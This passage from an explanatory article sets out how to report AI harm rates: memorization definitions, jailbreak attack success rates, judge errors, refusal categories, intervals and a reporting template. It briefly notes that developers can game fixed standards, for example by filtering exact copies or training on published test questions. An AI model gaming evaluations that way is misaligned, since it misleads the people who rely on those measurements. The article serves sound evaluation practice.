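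Some of the models in that test scored too close together to rank. On questions about sex, Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored 1.85, 1.82 and 1.81, each with a standard deviation of about 0.07 when the researchers resampled the questions. Changing the prompts changed the ranking, which changing the threshold had not done. When the researchers used a name to hint at a user's identity instead of stating it, bias scores fell by about 40% on average, and Grok-4 and Qwen3 235B, which had been the most biased models, became less biased than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

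### Definitions that put the same texts in opposite orders

A threshold doesn't have to be the same for every unit, and letting it vary can reverse an order completely. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B on strings from an artificial language with known grammar. They tracked three strings that appeared in the training data with different frequencies, and recorded when each began to count as memorized under three definitions:

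- **Recollection:** the model's loss on the string falls below a fixed value, here 0.2. (A lower loss means that the model predicts the string better.)
- **Counterfactual memorization:** the loss falls below that of a second model at the same stage of training, which never saw the string.
- **Contextual memorization:** the loss falls below the lowest value that the second model ever reaches.

The most frequent string met the recollection definition first, after 6 passes through the training data, and the others met it after 10 and 12 passes. Under both of the other definitions, the rarest string came first and the most frequent came last.

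The frequent string followed grammatical patterns that many other strings shared. The second model learned those patterns and predicted the string well without having seen it, so the first model had to do even better for its performance to count as memorization. The rare string had less in common with the rest of the data, so the second model predicted it less well, and the first model did not have to perform nearly as well to count as having memorized it.

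The experiment ranked strings within one model, but the same reasoning suggests that a fixed threshold could also misrank models. A model that is better at predicting unseen text will pass the threshold on more passages, even if it has memorized fewer of them. Comparing each model with its own results on unseen text of the same kind would remove much of that advantage.

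## What a report of a harm rate should state

A reader who sees only one harm rate per model can't tell whether a different threshold or number of tries would reverse the order of two models, but the tester often can tell from data the test already produced. Testers can therefore improve their reports largely by publishing more of the data they have, although some improvements require additional tries, human labels or control texts.

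### Existing guidance

Most official guidance covers what models can do, not how often they cause harm. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. In early December, NIST's news list still showed no final version. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests reporting results for each test item as well as totals, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

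The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) was written jointly by government bodies from nine countries and the EU. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and judges for every model, and checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. But it excludes refusal tests, adversarial tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and most harm rates come from one of these.

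The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Appendix 3 of the chapter requires tests to be valid and reproducible, and nobody can reproduce a harm rate without knowing the unit, threshold and number of tries. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must also match the capabilities of likely misusers, which seems to include a realistic number of tries. The chapter lets companies give less detail when the risk is lower, and exempts lighter-touch tests from Appendix 3.

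*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities, including the number of test items, the exact model version, which safeguards were on, the mean and maximum scores, and the number of runs. For copying by image models, *SolidMark* (Kriplani, Pham and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracking several similarity thresholds, because one threshold doesn't show how the scores are distributed.

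Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for attack success rates:

1. Define what the test measures, including what counts as success, which harmful requests the test set represents and what the attacker is able to do.
2. Compare only rates that estimate comparable quantities.
3. Check that answering each request would in fact be harmful.
4. Measure the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method, and correct for them where they differ.

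Nguyen and colleagues add a "minimum record" that would let someone else check the numbers and repeat the test:

- the criterion for success, and whether the rate counts answers or requests
- the text and source of every request, and how the testers chose them
- the versions and settings of the model and the attack
- the number of tries, the rule for stopping, and every prompt and answer in order
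- results for the unmodified requests with the same number of tries
- the judge's version, instructions, raw scores and threshold
- the human labels used to check the judge
- the variation between repeated runs of the whole test

This is a demanding list. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that all these records exist for their own study.

### Nine norms

The next table gives nine norms for reporting harm rates, with the published proposals or studies that support them.

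| Norm | Published basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the unit and denominator in the sentence that gives the rate | Nguyen and colleagues, except for the placement | A longer sentence |
| Give a curve, or rates for at least three thresholds | Kriplani and colleagues, for images | More figures to choose from |
| Give rates for one try and for many | Nguyen and colleagues | Many more answers to generate and judge |
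| Publish answer lengths, with rates per answer and per token where lengths differ | None | Marking the harmful passages |
| Give verbatim and near-verbatim rates with a held-out control | Individual studies only | Finding suitable control texts |
| Separate full refusals, partial compliance and blocked requests | Individual studies only | More disagreement between judges |
| Name the judge's version and report its errors for each model | Chouldechova and colleagues | Human labels for every model |
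| Give intervals that allow for repeated tries of the same prompt | NIST | Wider intervals |
| Release results for each item | Princeton University, citing NIST's draft | Risks of misuse and of training on the test |

The norms on answer length, near-verbatim copying and kinds of refusal don't come from any of the checklists.

### Units, lengths and thresholds

A report should state the unit in the same sentence as the rate, because people quote sentences without the methods section. GitHub's figure for how often Copilot copies code circulated as "0.1% of the time" without the definition of copying.

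A report of a harm rate should also state how the tester averaged the results. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of 90 requests about fraud and 50% of 10 requests about weapons. The harm rate is 14% if every request counts equally and 30% if the two categories count equally.

Publishing answer lengths takes almost no work. If two models split text into tokens differently, characters or words are a fairer measure of length. A rate per token takes more work because someone has to mark where each harmful passage starts and ends. That work is worthwhile when the harm is a separable passage, such as an insult or a copied paragraph. When an answer is harmful as a whole, as a plan for a fraud might be, the rate per answer and the average length are enough.

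A tester who has saved the scores can plot the harm rate against the threshold without running the model again. If the report has room for only three thresholds, a sensible choice is the conventional one, a much lower one and a much higher one. The tester should choose them before seeing the results. Two curves can cross and cross back between neighboring thresholds, which three points would not show, so the full curve is better if there is room.

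### One try and many

The same run can supply the rates for one try and for many, provided that the tester doesn't stop at the first harmful answer. If c of the n answers to a request are harmful, the chance that k answers drawn from those n include at least one harmful one is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 100 answers are harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 2% for one try and 19% for ten. Averaging this chance over all requests gives the harm rate for any number of tries up to n. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing this curve because it distinguishes a model that rarely fails on any one try from a model that withstands repeated tries.

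A test with 500 requests and 100 tries each produces 50,000 answers, all of which a person or an automated grader has to judge. The beta model of Feng and colleagues reduces this work, because 50 tries per request can be enough to estimate the rate for much larger numbers of tries.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking the judge on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the worst answer, because a judge's false alarms add up over repeated tries. A judge that is accurate on randomly chosen answers may do much worse on answers picked because they scored high.

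### Copying and refusals

Measuring a near-verbatim copying rate takes a lot of computation only when the rate covers many sampled outputs. People running a small test could measure it for greedy decoding alone and state that limit in the report.

Developers are best placed to supply a control because they can set aside a few thousand passages before training, from the same sources and years as the training data. Outsiders have to look for text written after the training data ended and remove any older quotations from it. Either way, the report should give the control's rate instead of only subtracting it, so readers can see how much ordinary prediction contributes.

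Five counts are enough for refusals: full compliance, partial compliance, refusal by the model, blocked by a filter, and no usable answer. They should add up to the number of requests. A reader can then calculate the refusal rate with or without blocked requests. Outside testers may sometimes be unable to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request, in which case they should report a combined figure and label it as combined.

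### The judge's wording and errors

A report should state the judge's instructions as well as its name and version, because the instructions are part of the measurement. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models 880 items from public datasets. They asked about each item in two wordings with the same meaning, and used each wording twice to separate the effect of the wording from the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

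Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, roughly three times the next largest. None of the tasks involved judging harm, but judges that rate an answer's specificity from 1 to 5 may be similarly sensitive. Bellibatlu and colleagues measure consistency, not accuracy, so a judge that is wrong in the same way every time gets a perfect score. A report therefore needs to give the judge's accuracy as well as its consistency.

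Measuring the judge's accuracy requires human labels for each model's answers. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of 200 harmless answers from one model, the margin of error on that figure is about 3 percentage points. A tester would need 1,200 such labels to do the same for six models.

The share of harmful answers that a judge misses is harder to measure. If 2% of a model's answers are harmful, a random sample of 500 contains only about ten. Labelling more of the flagged answers helps, but it can't reveal harmful answers that the judge didn't flag. The tester therefore needs to label samples of both flagged and unflagged answers and weight the results by each group's share of all answers.

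### Intervals and results for each item

Many answers to the same prompt tell a tester less than the same number of answers to different prompts. Suppose a tester collects 50 answers to each of 100 requests, and 5% of the 5,000 answers are harmful. If all the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. But answers to the same request tend to agree. If m is the number of answers per request and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance is larger by a factor of:

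1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.5, the factor is 25.5 and the margin for the wider population of similar requests grows to about 3.1 points. Doubling the number of answers per request would reduce it only to 3.0, while doubling the requests would reduce it to 2.2. A simple way to get a suitable interval is to redraw whole requests at random many times, each with all its answers, and see how much the rate varies.

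According to NIST, some existing ways of computing benchmark results give invalid estimates of uncertainty. The Princeton researchers also want reports to show how much each task's results vary between runs. A model that always fails on the same tasks is easier to fix than one with the same average that fails on different tasks each time.

Results for each request allow much finer comparisons between models. Suppose model P gives harmful answers to 30 of 300 requests and model Q to 18. Calculated from the totals alone, the difference is less than twice its standard error. But if P also gives harmful answers to all 18 of the requests that Q does, the models differ on only 12 requests, and P gives the harmful answer to every one. If the two models were equally safe, a split this one-sided, in either direction, would happen about once in 2,000 tests.

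These details also let readers correct mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues found that faulty comparisons often can't be corrected afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed logs, so they had to run their own experiments. Testers can publish such details in the shared database behind Evaluation Cards, a community project that collects test results along with settings such as temperature and maximum answer length.

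### Objections to fuller reporting

One number is easier to remember, compare and put in a contract. It also limits selective quotation, since a developer with six rates can advertise the most flattering one. Comparing models on more rates also produces more false alarms. If two models are equally safe, six independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 26% chance of showing at least one statistically significant difference. The chance is lower for rates at neighbouring thresholds, because they are calculated from the same answers, but it doesn't disappear.

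These are good reasons to have a headline number, but not to publish it alone. The tester can name the main rate before the test, then publish it above a table of the other rates. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a single indicator hides the separate contributions of harm, effort and settings, so readers need the table even when the headline number is well chosen.

Developers can also game fixed reporting standards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED Canada, the Canadian government's innovation department, warns that overly rigid rules could encourage this. For example, a filter against exact copying can bring the verbatim rate to zero while near-copies continue. Reporting rates at several thresholds makes this harder because the developer has to lower all of them. A developer can still train a model on published test questions. ISED Canada concludes that testers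 have to withhold a large share of the questions to reduce this risk substantially, which conflicts with full release.

Publishing a model's answers may spread personal data, copyrighted text or instructions for crimes. Readers can usually recalculate the rate with a different threshold, unit or number of tries without seeing the answers. A file that lists each answer's request number, try number, score, label and length, and whether a filter intervened, is enough. For copying, the file can give the length of the match and the number of edits instead of the passage.

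Such a file isn't enough to apply a new judge, because the judge needs the answers. ISED Canada suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the model's developer. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show sensitive details to an independent third party and publish a statement from it. This protects the material but requires readers to trust the third party.

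Cost is another objection, especially for small organizations. The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A tester with little money can still state the unit, save the scores, publish the lengths and calculate a proper interval. These steps should come before running more tries or collecting thousands of human labels.

### When a single standard setting is better

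A developer that tracks one model from month to month should keep the same prompts, judge, threshold and number of tries. If it has to change one of them, it should report the harm rates under both the old and new versions for at least one month, so that readers can tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

A single setting is also better for decisions with a fixed rule, such as releasing a model only if its harm rate is below 1%. A developer allowed to choose the threshold after seeing the results could pick one that the model passes. McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask whether developers registered in advance which results would change their conclusions.

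Sometimes the purpose of a test leaves only one reasonable threshold. A test for leaked phone numbers should require the complete number, and rates for half a number would add little. If a report only needs to show which of two models is worse, and an earlier test found a large gap between their harm rates at every threshold, one threshold is enough to check that the order still holds.

With a budget of 1,000 answers, trying 1,000 different requests once each usually gives a better estimate of harm in ordinary use than trying 20 requests 50 times each. The result would provide little information about the risk from a persistent attacker, and the report should state that limit.

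### A vague claim rewritten

The claim "the model memorizes 1% of its training data" doesn't say how much text the tester supplied, how much the model had to reproduce, how closely or in how many tries. It also doesn't say which part of the training data the tester examined. With the published figures for OLMo 2 32B, a full statement could read:

Given the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data, OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next 50 exactly for 0.61% of the articles (95% interval 0.5% to 0.8%), with one greedy answer per article. Allowing up to five token edits raised the rate to 1.62% (1.4% to 1.9%). For at least 2.57% of the articles, a single randomly sampled answer had at least a 0.1% chance of matching within five edits. For 5,000 articles created after the training data ended, the three rates were 0.02%, 0.06% and 0.10%.

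A headline could shorten this to "OLMo 2 32B copies 0.6% of tested Wikipedia openings word for word in one try". Both versions apply only to the tested openings. A rate for the training data as a whole would require a random sample of all of it, because the openings of Wikipedia articles may be copied around the web more often than most text. The full statement also covers only one suffix length, so a complete report would add rates for a shorter and a longer one.

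The following template works for most harm rates. The last row before the records depends on the kind of harm.

| Part | Text to complete |
|---|---|
| Rate | [Model, version and settings] [did what] in __% of __ [answers, requests, passages or users] from [test set] (95% interval __ to __). |
| Threshold | A [unit] counts if [criterion and threshold]. At [lower threshold] the rate is __%, and at [higher threshold] it is __%. |
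| Tries | The rate is __% with one try per prompt. With __ tries, __% of prompts had at least one harmful answer. |
| Length | Answers averaged __ tokens, and __% of all tokens were in harmful passages. |
| Judge | [Judge, version and instructions] wrongly flagged __% of this model's harmless answers and missed __% of its harmful ones. |
| Refusals | The model complied fully with __% of requests and partly with __%, and refused __%. Filters blocked __%, and __% got no usable answer. |
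| Copying | __% of passages matched exactly and __% within __ edits. The control rates were __% and __%. |
| Records | Results for each item are at [location]. [Who] can see the full answers. |

Testers who can't fill in a line that applies to their test should write "not measured" instead of deleting the line. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the tester skipped the measurement or left out an unwelcome result.
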